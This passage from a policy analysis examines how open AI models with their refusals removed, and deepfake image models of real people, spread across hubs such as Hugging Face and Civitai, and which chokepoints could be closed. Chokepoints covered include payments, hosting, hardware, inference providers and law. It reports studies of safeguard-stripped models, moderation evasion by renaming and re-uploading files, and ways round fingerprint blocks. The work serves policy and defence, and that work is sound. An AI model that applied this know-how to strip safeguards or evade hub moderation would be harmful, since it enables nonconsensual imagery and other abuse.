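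Other researchers have reached similar totals by different methods. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 Hugging Face repositories using keywords. The keywords included "roleplay" and "unlock", so the total probably includes some models with their safeguards intact. A study by Lin and colleagues, which 10a Labs cites, started from a small set of known examples, trained a program to find similar models, and identified about 11,000.

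Sokhansanj also tested whether the modified models comply with unsafe requests, as their names suggest. Unmodified models complied with 19.2% of unsafe requests on average, and 20 modified ones complied with 80.0%. Some modified models with 14 billion weights complied as often as models with 70 billion, so users with modest hardware don't have to accept more refusals. The test measured how often models complied, not the quality of their answers, and a small model's answer to a dangerous question may still be poor.

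### What closing the three largest accounts would do

10a Labs calls redistribution the narrowest point in the path, so the largest redistributors are an obvious target. A rough calculation shows how much a hub could gain by removing them.

The 3,471 originals have 8,164 copies, an average of 2.4 each. The three largest accounts published 2,905, 936 and 364 of these copies, a total of 4,205. Removing those would leave 3,959 copies, or about 1.1 per original. The originals would still be online, so the average number of repositories per model would fall 36%, from 3.4 to 2.1.

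This assumes that nobody uploads replacements and that the copies are spread evenly, which they are not. One producer's 192 originals have about 1,800 copies, more than nine each on average, while everyone else's average fewer than two. Even if the copies had landed on originals at random, the share of originals with no compressed copy would rise from about 10% to 32% after the removals (e<sup>−2.35</sup> and e<sup>−1.14</sup>). Since copies cluster on popular models, the real shares are probably higher. The removals would therefore mostly affect obscure models, and someone looking for a popular one would still find several versions.

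The assumption about replacements is even less safe. Compressing a model requires free software and no training, and at least one of the large accounts has automated much of the work. Its operators could open a new account, or another redistributor could take over the requests it receives.

Counting copies may still understate what a hub could achieve, because downloads are concentrated in far fewer accounts than uploads are. In Sokhansanj's data, the top 20 providers had nearly 86% of all downloads. If a hub closed those accounts, many people would have to look elsewhere at least once, much as the booters' customers did after the police seizures. But download figures include repeat downloads by the same person, and they don't show whether someone who failed to find one version would have settled for another.

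One of the three accounts, which had published 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face along with all its models after 10a Labs had finished collecting data. By the same arithmetic, its removal cut the average from 2.4 copies per original to 2.1. 10a Labs writes that the account's copies persist elsewhere but has no count of them because its data end before the removal. The removal would not have affected the originals or other redistributors' versions. 10a Labs does not say whether Hugging Face or the account's owner removed the profile.

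Closing the bulk converter's account to remove its 364 stripped models would also remove more than 25,000 ordinary ones. A hub can avoid that by deleting individual files.

### Civitai and the models of real people

Image models spread slightly differently, because people mostly share small add-ons. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a file of extra weights that steers a general image model towards a particular style, character or face. A person can make one in about 15 minutes on a home computer with a powerful graphics card, using as few as 20 photographs of the target, according to *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025).

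These Oxford researchers counted the models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a hub for image models that opened in November 2022. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times. Almost 2,400 were uploaded in December 2024 alone. The models came from 2,804 people. About half of them shared a single model, while one person shared 975.

Hawkins and colleagues also read the names and descriptions of 15,349 models on Civitai and Hugging Face and identified 2,083 that imitated real people, 96% of them women. Some of the "celebrities" were barely public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. For ethical reasons the researchers generated no images, so they could not test how realistic or sexual the results were, but nearly 5,000 of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy". Wagner and Cetinic's *Perpetuating Misogyny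 with Generative AI* (2025) found a similar total in its survey of 221,304 Civitai models, of which 33,804 imitated real people.

At the time, Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people on its pages but allowed models that could make them, so an uploader could advertise such a model with a modest portrait. In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people, citing pressure from payment companies and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. The Oxford researchers welcomed the ban in a note added to their press release, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, and expected it to remove all the models they had analysed.

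Civitai gave uploaders a short time to prepare before it deleted anything. Users had begun organising on the chat service Discord earlier that month, when the first signs of stricter rules appeared. After the announcement, they hurried to save what they could, and some shared a program that copied models from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches. Microsoft asks judges for secret orders to avoid giving botnet operators this kind of warning.

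Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. 404 Media found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face in July 2025. By those figures, about a tenth of the deleted models had reappeared on one other hub within two months. That is a minimum, because it leaves out private copies and other websites. The re-uploaders may also have saved the most popular models first, in which case the surviving tenth would account for more than a tenth of the models' use.

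The models had names such as "LORA" or "Test model" on Hugging Face, so a search for an actress's name would not find them. People had to use a separate archive site, which listed the banned models with sample pictures and links to the new copies. The ban therefore made the models harder to find, at least for anyone who didn't know about the archive.

More than a week after the 404 Media report, the models were still up on Hugging Face, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Transformer sent the company a list of the models' addresses, and by July 24 Hugging Face had deleted some of them but not all. The accounts of the most prolific uploaders stayed open, although just a few users appeared to have uploaded much of the collection. Hugging Face said its team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines and asked people to report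 it. As with phishing pages, files came down when somebody asked, but the women whose faces the models copied often had no way of knowing there was anything to report.

### What remained in 2026

*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), a broader survey of the same trade a year after the ban, covers 23,947 harmful image models from eight hubs, with data up to May 31, 2026. It counted a model as harmful if its page advertised something that at least one major hub prohibits or restricts. This definition is broad enough to include models that copy characters owned by someone else, which made up 38% of the total. About three-quarters of the models involved sex or nudity, much of it probably legal. But 935 imitated real people, and 1,105 advertised sexual content involving minors. Two people checked a sample of 500 and agreed with the AI classifier 90% of the time.

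The count of 935 is not comparable with the much larger Oxford total, so the difference between them does not show that the ban worked. Wang and colleagues searched for words such as "nudify", which would miss a model whose page gives only an actress's name, or one that an archivist has renamed "Test model".

Wang and colleagues also found 8,318 harmful models listed on the archive site. Of these, 997 (12%) were no longer on Civitai but were still available through the archive. They describe all 997 as banned, though uploaders can also withdraw their own models.

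Many of the archive's models arrived on a single day, April 24, 2025. Civitai had tightened its content rules the day before, a month ahead of the ban on real people. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sudden migration and suggest that the new rules may have influenced where developers chose to publish. But every harmful model on the archive is a copy from somewhere else, so the archive may have imported them in bulk while their creators stayed where they were. New harmful uploads to Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May, which supports that reading. Those counts probably include only models that were still online when the researchers collected their data, so they may omit some that had been deleted.

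The archive stores few files itself. For about a quarter of its harmful models, it links to files on Hugging Face, which Wang and colleagues traced to 942 repositories run by 424 accounts. Two repositories appeared to hold the same 9,982 files. Most of the 942 had a missing or empty description, and only 12% carried Hugging Face's label for adult material. Hugging Face relies heavily on user reports, and a repository with no description is unlikely to attract any.

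Hubs also copy models from one another to enlarge their catalogues. On SeaArt, 93% of the harmful models came from Civitai. Four creators who objected to this copying filled the descriptions of 12 models with politically sensitive Chinese phrases, partly in the hope that a strictly moderated hub would delete any unauthorised copy.

By mid-2026 people no longer had to download a model from Hugging Face to misuse it, because the site's Spaces feature let them run models in a web browser. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined the most widely used Spaces and set up some of their own for *Unmoderated by Design*, an audit published in July by AI Forensics. They found that 73% of the requests they monitored were sexual, and that 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Only 3% of the Spaces showed any sign of moderation. The audit left out private and restricted-access Spaces,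 and it relied partly on an AI model to judge the results.

Two days later, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) cited the same research in a letter to Hugging Face. In one test, seven of nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces readily undressed a clothed woman in a picture. The committee questioned what, if anything, the company was doing to protect women and children.

Spaces are a different problem from the re-uploaded files. Neither the audit nor the letter shows how many of the 5,000 models are still on Hugging Face. The surveys count files and downloads, so they don't show whether people made fewer abusive images after Civitai's ban.

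### Blocking files by fingerprint

The re-uploaders changed the models' names but not the files, which gave Hugging Face a way to recognise them. Civitai identifies each file by its SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. Identical files always have the same hash, and changing a single bit produces a completely different one. The hash doesn't depend on the file's name or the text on its page, so a model of an actress keeps the same hash when someone uploads it again as "Test model".

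Wagner and Cetinic gave the 404 Media reporter a spreadsheet of deleted models with their fingerprints. The reporter entered those details on the archive site and found copies on Hugging Face. If Civitai shared the fingerprints of the files it had deleted, Hugging Face could check every upload against them and refuse any match, without anyone opening the file or judging what it does. With 50,000 fingerprints on the list, the chance that an unrelated file matches one of them is 50,000 divided by 2<sup>256</sup>, or about 4 in 10<sup>73</sup>.

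Wang and colleagues recommend that hubs share such fingerprints and tell one another when they remove a model. Their figures suggest that if Hugging Face blocked every harmful file it hosts that the archive links to, this would affect about a quarter of the archive's harmful models, and some of those also have copies elsewhere.

Fingerprint matching fails once a file's contents change. Compression rounds the weights, so a 4-bit copy has a different fingerprint from its original. A little extra training, or a blend with another model, also changes the fingerprint. People routinely modify language models in these ways without trying to evade a block. A list of fingerprints for the 3,471 originals that 10a Labs found would have matched none of the 8,164 compressed copies. A hub could add the compressed files to the list, but one original can yield several sizes and formats, and the next redistributor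 may produce files that are not on it.

Fingerprints suit image add-ons better because these files are already small, so people who copy them have little reason to compress them. The archivists also had a reason to leave the files unchanged, since visitors could look up a banned model by its old fingerprint. Altering the files to get past a block would have broken that lookup unless the archivists recorded which new file replaced which old one. But blocking known fingerprints can't stop a person with 20 photographs from making a new model of the same woman. Some creators make models to order, and one group that Wang and colleagues identified had completed 914 commissions.

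A more tolerant test could compare the weights themselves. Compressed weights stay close to the originals, so the test would recognise many compressed copies. But a stripped model is also close to the harmless model it came from, and the difference between them can be smaller than the rounding error from compression. A poorly designed test would block the harmless model and its legitimate derivatives too.

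Hubs would also have to agree on which files belong on a shared list, because a match shows only that another hub banned the file. Civitai's ban covered two models of Vladimir Putin that someone might want for satire. 404 Media found nothing in Hugging Face's content policy that explicitly forbade models of real people, but Hawkins and colleagues thought such models probably broke Hugging Face's rule against publishing content without the consent of the people in it.

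## Which services do harmful models still depend on?

Blocking files on a hub does not affect copies that people already have. But people who make fake nude images typically use a service that runs the model in the cloud, according to AI Forensics. Such a service has to take payments, stay online, attract customers and have access to powerful chips. Any of these needs can be a chokepoint if many harmful uses depend on it and few suppliers can meet it. Closing a chokepoint achieves little if users can quickly find another supplier, or if most of them did not depend on it.

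### Three banks behind the spam

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced how spammers made money. They collected nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010, followed them to shops selling medicines, replica watches and counterfeit software, and placed more than 100 orders. They obtained bank details for 76 purchases, which went through only 13 banks. Three of those banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods advertised in the spam, and one, in Azerbaijan, handled more than 60%.

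Other suppliers were concentrated too. One Russian registrar had sold almost 40% of the domains. But a spammer could buy a new domain for under a dollar and choose among thousands of hosts, while a new account for taking card payments took days or weeks to arrange. The researchers found no intermediary that would open one in less than five days. When they placed more orders over the next four months, many sellers had changed banks, but only one new bank had appeared.

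A seller who loses an account can also lose all the money the bank is holding back, sometimes hundreds of thousands of dollars. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) explain in *Priceless* that banks commonly hold back 10% of a high-risk seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines.

To find a seller's bank, an investigator buys something from the seller's site and traces the payment. The investigator then complains to the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, which warns the bank that it may be fined. Unless the bank contests the complaint, it must stop the sales or face rising fines, according to Krebs on Security (2012).

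McCoy and colleagues followed 40 sales networks for two years while trademark owners used this process against them. A focused campaign nearly ended credit card sales of counterfeit software. Campaigns against online pharmacies were less careful and did less damage. Some pharmacies closed, and others turned to riskier ways of taking payment and completed fewer orders.

The method also hurt vDOS, a "booter" that sold DDoS attacks. Researchers from New York University posed as customers of about a dozen booters to identify their PayPal accounts, which PayPal then seized. Monthly revenue at vDOS fell from more than $42,000 to just over $20,000, according to PYMNTS. It still kept nearly half its income, and customers who left may have bought attacks elsewhere.

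By 2016 the companies that processed payments for counterfeiters had systems to block investigators' test purchases while letting real orders through, and they shared blacklists of suspected investigators, according to McCoy (2016).

Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks that issue cards refuse certain kinds of online payment to the few banks that served spammers. A small number of test purchases would keep the list of those banks current, and issuers could update it faster than sellers could open new accounts. American issuers had already blocked some online gambling payments this way. The proposal relies on customers paying by card, which was almost universal in 2010.

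### The suppliers of undressing websites

Websites that undress people in photographs are the best-documented business that uses openly available models. Such tools are typically built on image generators that anyone can download, such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, according to *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank. A customer uploads a photograph, usually gets one to five free images and then pays, sometimes as little as $1 per image.

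Two surveys have identified the sites' suppliers. Lakatos examined 85 sites for the online publication Indicator in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (2025), and ISD examined 181 in March 2026.

| Service | Supplier | Sites using it | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting or content delivery | Amazon or Cloudflare | 62 of 85 (73%) | Indicator |
| Sign-in | Google | 53 of 85 (62%) | Indicator |
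| Content delivery and protection from attacks | Cloudflare | 104 of 181 (57%) | ISD |
| Hosting of the site's pages | Vercel | 28 of 181 (15%) | ISD |
| Domain registration | Namecheap | 65 of 181 (36%) | ISD |
| Tool for managing tracking code | Google | 93 of 181 (51%) | ISD |

These shares mostly reflect how popular the suppliers are with websites of every kind, so a large share doesn't necessarily make a supplier a chokepoint. Cloudflare could drop 104 sites at once, but their operators could sign up with a competitor. ISD found that most sites use common web software that makes it quick to set up again elsewhere, and concluded that suppliers would have to act together. It found no evidence that the suppliers knew what they were supporting.

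There are also fewer operators than sites. Among 28 sites with heavy traffic, ISD found at least 12 groups of domains with identical icons, a sign of common ownership. An operator with several domains can lose one and keep trading. The owners are hard to find because 80% of the domains' registration records hide their names. One of the busiest sites had company registrations in England and Belize, and terms of service governed by Estonian law.

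Google could easily remove its sign-in button from the sites, but this would probably do them little harm, because they could ask customers for an email address and password instead.

### How the sites take money

Payment is harder to target on these sites than it was for spam. ISD found references to the payment company Square on 39 of the 181 sites, to Stripe on about 25 and to PayPal on 20, but it did not check whether the sites could take payments through them. It followed the payments on some of the busiest sites and found that "pay by card" often led to a company that turned the customer's money into cryptocurrency. The customer sees a familiar Visa form, but the bank may have no sign that the money is for an undressing site. Lakatos identified one such intermediary, Luxury Fintech, through which some sites took card payments using services such as Coinbase and Mercuryo.

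At least four of the 28 sites also accepted Stars, a currency that customers buy inside the messaging app Telegram through Apple's or Google's app store. Many undressing bots on Telegram accept only Stars. Apple and Google ban undressing apps but, in effect, process payments for these bots. If they refused to sell Stars, they would cut off an important source of money for the bots, but they would also stop people from buying Stars for harmless purposes.

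One site with more than a million monthly visitors accepted 12 cryptocurrencies. It also recruited "dealers" to take payments through their personal accounts on services such as Venmo and Revolut, and advertised earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month.

Pressure on payments still matters. Many customers will not buy cryptocurrency directly, and the intermediaries they use instead depend on banks and card networks. Investigators could make test purchases and complain to those banks and networks. Payment companies also influence businesses that want to stay respectable. Civitai, for example, banned models of real people under pressure from them. But complaints about the undressing sites would have to cover the card intermediaries, Telegram's Stars and personal payment apps at about the same time.

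The sites earn enough to make that effort worthwhile. One gave ISD's researchers no information directly, but it publicly claims to have paid more than $2.6 million to people who bring in customers, at up to 40% of each sale. If that is true, those sales came to at least $6.5 million.

### What enforcement has changed

In March 2026, ISD still found undressing apps in both Apple's and Google's stores using ordinary search terms. By June the same searches no longer returned them, so both companies had apparently acted. MrDeepFakes, a well-known site for sharing fake pornography, closed in 2025, and American authorities have since seized similar sites. Closing a sharing site makes abusive images harder to publish, but people can still create them elsewhere.

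Advertising has been harder to stop. In June 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, promised to crack down on adverts for AI nudifiers. It ran more than 25,000 of them in 2025, according to Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* (2026), which found at least 4,431 more after December 4. Some led to services that never delivered an image and were apparently scams.

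The sites kept their visitors. Ten of the leading sites had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025). The following winter, ISD counted 40 million unique visitors a month across its 181 sites. This isn't evidence of rapid growth, because ISD's list also includes general face-swapping and image-editing tools, which many people visit for other purposes.

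Over half the visits to the ten busiest sites in ISD's study came from people who went directly to the address. Search engines accounted for 25%, links on other websites for 16%, and display adverts and social media combined for less than 7%. Removing adverts and app listings may be worthwhile, particularly for teenagers, but it would mostly affect people who have not yet found a site, because existing customers would keep coming back.

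### Free apps on Hugging Face

Some people do not need to pay, because Hugging Face's Spaces run image-editing models for free. AI Forensics gave nine leading models there an AI-generated picture of a woman and one plain request for the same pose and face "but topless", and seven complied. The researchers did not try to trick the models, so other wording might have worked on the remaining two.

The researchers set up their own Spaces, which ran for a week and answered every request with an error message instead of an image. The Spaces received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. Roughly 650 of those sought to undress or sexualise somebody in a picture, although nobody had advertised the Spaces for that purpose. In 6.7% of the sexual requests, about 53, the target was a minor. Only 3.6% involved a recognisable person, so blocking celebrities' names would miss nearly all of them.

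The sample covers one week and a few Spaces. An AI model sorted the requests, and people checked only some of the results. Users looking for an unrestricted tool may also try many Spaces, which would inflate the share of sexual requests.

This use depends on the decisions of Hugging Face, which hosts the Spaces and could require them to check pictures before showing them. A few already used a free program that recognises explicit images and returns an error instead. That check could stop many casual users, but people can also download the models, and a Space's owner could move the app to another host.

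A company that keeps its model's weights private has more control. In January 2026, after public anger over sexualised images from Grok, the chatbot built into X, its developer xAI restricted image editing to paying users and then added safeguards against undressing. ISD found 428,000 posts between November and April 1 that asked Grok to change a woman's appearance, but only about 15,000 were from March, when Grok appeared to have stopped complying.

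Neither kind of control reaches people who run models themselves. *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) found that technically skilled makers of these images tend to use forums such as 4chan. ISD similarly found that posts on X mostly linked to commercial sites, while 4chan users shared guides and open-source software.

### Why the largest models need a data centre

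Hardware is the strongest remaining constraint on people who want to run the most capable open models, because a computer must hold all of a model's weights in fast memory to answer quickly.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1,400 gigabytes at 4 bits (half a byte) each. The table compares Kimi K3 with smaller models and shows how many 80-gigabyte data-centre chips each would need to hold its weights alone.

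| Model size | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 6 GB | 1.5 GB | Ordinary laptop |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | Ordinary laptop |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | One 80 GB chip |
| 1 trillion (Kimi K2) | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | 7 chips |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | 18 chips |

The real requirements are somewhat higher because the computer also has to store the conversation and intermediate results. Serving many people at once takes more chips.

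A user could get around the limit, slowly, by keeping the model on a disk and loading only the weights needed at each step. Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, uses only about 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token (a word or part of a word), or about 16 gigabytes at 4 bits. A fast home drive reads about seven gigabytes a second, so a 1,000-token answer would take nearly 40 minutes. Keeping the most-used weights in memory would shorten that, but the method would still be too slow for most purposes, and Kimi K3 is almost three times as large as K2.

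Most people who want to use a model of that size will therefore pay an inference provider, which can see who its customers are and close their accounts. Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, writes in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal, that size is "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property". Anyone with enough money could run a version of Kimi K3 with its refusals removed in a country that tolerates it, and sell access to the rest of the world. Researchers have already removed refusals from Kimi K2, though Hadley notes that doing this to very large models often damages their performance.

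### Should inference providers vet their customers?

Hadley proposes that inference providers carry out proportionate checks on customers who run stripped models at scale. The article does not define "at scale" or specify the checks. They could resemble a bank's checks on a new business customer, covering who the customer is, what service it offers and who can use it.

The main advantage of checks by computing providers is that they target people who sell access to others. A service with thousands of users needs many chips for a long time, so a provider would notice it more easily than one person's experiment. Few companies can run a model as large as Kimi K3, so checks by a small number of them could cover much of its use.

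A provider that offers a fixed list of models knows which ones its customers use, but many companies rent out machines and let customers decide what to load. Those companies would have to inspect customers' files to find a model stripped of its safeguards. Many customers would object, since they rent their own machines partly to keep their data private.

Running a stripped model is also weak evidence of bad intent, since most of the applications that 10a Labs found could serve legitimate purposes. A security company might use a stripped model to test its clients' defences. Checks would therefore have to consider what the customer does with the model, which takes longer and leaves more room for error.

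Vetting customers might also move the business elsewhere. When China tightened its domain rules, spammers switched to Russian names within weeks. Similarly, a customer refused by one inference provider can try another. The scheme would not cover the permissive countries that Hadley warns about. But a foreign service still needs chips, customers and a way to take payment, so vetting would work better alongside pressure on payments.

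Finally, models that have not been stripped also give harmful help. Hadley's organisation tested 27 models on requests related to terrorism and found that about a third of nearly 2,500 answers gave real assistance. The models complied with 17% of requests when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher. The two stripped models in the test complied with 89% and 100%. Vetting would push some users back to ordinary models that refuse more often, but it would not cut them off from harmful answers.

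Together the objections weigh against checking every customer. They are weaker against checking the few customers who resell access to very large stripped models, because the provider has a long business relationship with them and a large bill to examine.

### Sixteen thousand open servers

Smaller models are much more scattered. For *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), Xu, Li and colleagues searched the internet daily from February 2025 to February 2026 for computers running Ollama, a free program that downloads and runs models. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but a common way of installing it, and the setup described in many online tutorials, let anyone on the internet use it without a password.

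The researchers found 152,137 different addresses over the year, and 16,059 on the last day. Half the addresses appeared on five days or fewer, and about a quarter only once. As with botnets, the yearly total overstates the number of machines. The addresses belonged to 4,465 separate networks. The ten largest hosting companies accounted for 47% of the daily observations, and the largest, Alibaba Cloud, for just under 10%. Even if all ten removed every such server, more than half of the daily observations would remain.

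The models were mostly small. The most common one has 135 million weights and takes up 271 megabytes, less than many phone apps. Versions of DeepSeek's and Meta's models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights were also widespread.

Xu and colleagues recorded the names of installed models but sent them no requests, so their study does not show how many people used the servers for harm. Many owners had probably left their servers open by mistake. The scan also missed servers on other ports and computers behind a firewall or home router, which include most laptops. It would not find people who take care to hide a model, so private use is probably more scattered than these figures suggest.

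Hosting companies could warn these customers or block outside access to the port that Ollama uses. That would stop strangers from using the servers for free, but the owners could keep running their models. Owners also rarely update the software. For each of five security flaws that Xu and colleagues tracked, no more than 2.9% of the servers running an affected version had been updated by the end of the study.

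### Who is delayed?

Closing a chokepoint mostly delays people who have no other way to get what it supplies. Commey (2026) makes this argument in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* about the earlier decision of whether to publish a model's weights at all. If the developer withholds them, others may still find a substitute by stealing the model, copying its behaviour or using a foreign competitor's model.

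Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate, λ. The chance that a group has no substitute after *t* years is then e<sup>−λt</sup>, which is also the chance that publishing the model gives the group something new. In the paper's example, λ is 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders such as volunteer software maintainers. After a year, 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would lack a substitute, so withholding the model would hold back a larger share of defenders than of sophisticated attackers.

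But nearly all casual misusers would still be waiting for access, because they have almost no other route. Publishing the weights helps them most, which is the strongest reason for restriction in the model. Removable safeguards can be worth having for the same reason. An expert can remove them, but many casual users won't, and Commey's example assumes that safeguards deter 62% of casual misuse.

The rates are illustrative, and the conclusions depend on them. In the main example, the best policy gives selected defenders access for about 1.7 years before publication, but it is only slightly better than publishing immediately with safeguards. When Commey tried thousands of other combinations, permanent restriction was best in 8% of cases under a narrow range of assumptions and 32% under a wide one. The model is more useful for identifying what to measure than for choosing a policy.

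If inference providers refused to run a widely copied model, such as Kimi K3 with its safeguards removed, a government agency could buy its own chips and a criminal group might find a foreign host. A curious teenager would probably give up, and so might a small security team that wanted the model for defence.

### Ranking the chokepoints

The table ranks the services by how much of the use now passing through them would continue if the main suppliers refused to provide them, starting with the services where the least would continue. The order is a judgement, since nobody has tested most of these refusals on AI services. None of them would affect people who run small models on their own computers.

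| Rank | Service closed | What would survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data-centre hardware for the largest models | Organisations with their own chips, and services in countries that do not take part |
| 2 | Card payments, card intermediaries and Telegram Stars | Free services, and customers who pay directly in cryptocurrency |
| 3 | Free apps on Hugging Face | The same models on other hosts or on users' own computers, and paid sites |
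| 4 | Shielding and web hosting | Most sites, after a move to another supplier |
| 5 | App stores, adverts and sign-in buttons | Most existing customers, who already know the address |
| 6 | Domain names | Nearly all sites, under new names within a day or two |

Payment ranks above the free apps because a seller may need weeks to arrange a new way to take cards, while the owner of a free app can put it up elsewhere in minutes. Domain names rank last because booters quickly replaced seized ones, although many of their customers took much longer to find the new ones.

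Hardware may not remain the main dependency, because developers keep making smaller models that can do what larger ones did before. One method, distillation, trains a small model to imitate a large one. Hadley notes that a small specialised model can outperform a large general one in its narrow field, and a criminal may need only one field. According to Commey, the smaller of the two open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025 runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, and the larger fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip. Sokhansanj's tests showed that removing refusals also works on small models.

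Kimi K3 needs 1,400 gigabytes of memory. An equally capable model would have to be nearly 90 times smaller to run on a computer with 16 gigabytes, which means halving its size about six and a half times. If the memory needed for a given level of ability halved every year, that would take about six and a half years. If it halved every four months, it would take a little over two. Anyone with a good laptop could then run a model as capable as Kimi K3 is now, though newer and larger models would still need a data centre.

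## On what legal grounds can a model be removed, and who loses when it is?

Banks, hosts and model hubs can drop a customer under their own terms, without going to court. Forcing them to do so, or punishing a model's maker, requires a law or contract that the model violates. Botnets and cracked software almost always violate one, but harmful AI models often do not.

### Why a stripped model may break no licence

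Botnet operators use other people's computers without permission, which is a crime in most countries. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also lets companies sue over their losses, and Microsoft has done so alongside trademark claims. Cracked copies of Cobalt Strike infringed Fortra's copyright. In both cases, a company with the money to sue had its own legal claim.

There is no such claim against a copy of DeepSeek's R1 with its refusals removed. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy, alter and sell the work if they keep the copyright notice. That covers removing the refusals and publishing the result, as well as compressing the model and redistributing it. People choose to download the file, so nobody has broken into a computer. DeepSeek could object to the use of its name, but the uploader would probably just rename the file.

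The law is unsettled on whether copyright protects a model's weights, because copyright covers works that people create, and software calculates the weights during training. Developers can still send copyright notices, and hosts often comply because American law shields them from liability if they remove the material promptly. In March 2023 Meta sent GitHub a notice about a program that downloaded leaked copies of its first Llama model, which Meta had meant only for approved researchers. GitHub took the program down, but the leaked weights kept circulating.

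Some licences forbid harmful uses. Meta's terms for Llama 4 ban using it for malware or child sexual abuse material, and ban removing its safety measures. The image generator Stable Diffusion first appeared under a licence that lists forbidden uses and requires anyone who shares a modified version to pass on the same restrictions.

Normally only the developer who granted such a licence can enforce it. A woman whose face someone has copied into an image model is not a party to it, and neither is a hospital that suffers an attack. The developer would have to find an uploader who is often anonymous, prove the breach and pay for the case, while other people would get most of the benefit. For much the same reason, banks ignored the sites that recruited money launderers. Llama models with their safeguards removed are easy to find despite Meta's terms.

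A developer has more reason to enforce licence terms that protect its income. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), Kimi K3's licence requires a company that sells access to models and earns more than $20 million in 12 months to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. This term gives Moonshot a claim against a large inference provider that has no such agreement, but not against a small website that sells access to a stripped copy.

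### Laws against the tool itself

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator", regardless of any licence. The term means anything made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images, and the maximum sentence is five years. The definition includes programs, services and "information in electronic form", so it covers a model file. An ordinary image model that somebody could misuse presumably falls outside the definition, but a person who trains that model on abuse images has adapted it.

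The offence covers possession, so it applies to a copy on a private laptop that never contacts another computer, but police still have to find the laptop. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a related power that may help. Border officers can require a person they reasonably suspect of carrying digital abuse images to unlock their devices.

A website that stores the file for a user commits no offence if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly once it finds out. A British host that ignores a complaint therefore risks prosecution, which gives the complaint more weight than the voluntary reports that most phishing takedowns rely on. Company directors who consent to the offence are also liable. The Act protects investigators, as well as people who were sent a generator without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable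 time.

The law received royal assent on April 29, 2026. In *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), the law firm Kingsley Napley expected it to take effect on June 29, but in late August the government's legislation website still listed the offence as not yet in force. The same Act creates offences for tools that make fake intimate images of a person, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*, and those would cover undressing websites.

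The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who makes an AI system available in the EU, and two new prohibitions under it took effect on December 2, 2026. According to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, they ban marketing, deploying or using systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent. The European Commission had not proposed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that governments and the European Parliament each added a version during negotiations.

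The ban covers more than tools built for undressing people. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, providers need adequate safeguards against foreseeable misuse and must correct reported misuse. Someone who only uses a system breaks the ban only by making such material with it. The image-editing Spaces that undressed a woman on a plain request look like obvious targets, but it is less clear whether Hugging Face counts as their provider or only the people who built them do.

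Under the AI Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. The ban applies to systems, so it fits an undressing app much better than a file of weights on a hub. The Act's duties for users exempt private, non-professional use, so someone running a model privately on a laptop would generally be outside the ban, though national criminal law may still apply. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, criticises the Act's exemption for "free and open-source" models as ambiguous. A strict reading would leave most open-weight models outside the exemption, while a loose one could let risky models escape scrutiny. The exemption does not protect systems that the Act prohibits outright.

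American federal law concentrates on images rather than the models that make them. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required websites that host users' posts to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. A woman could use the law to remove a nude sample picture of herself from a model's page, but the model would stay online and could make thousands more. She could then request the removal of each new picture as it appeared.

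| Law | A model file on a hub | A copy on a private laptop | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| British offence on child abuse image generators | Covered, but the host is liable only once it knows | Covered | Passed in April 2026, not in force in late August |
| EU ban on undressing and child abuse systems | Probably not covered without an app around it | Generally not covered if the use is private | In force since December 2, 2026 |
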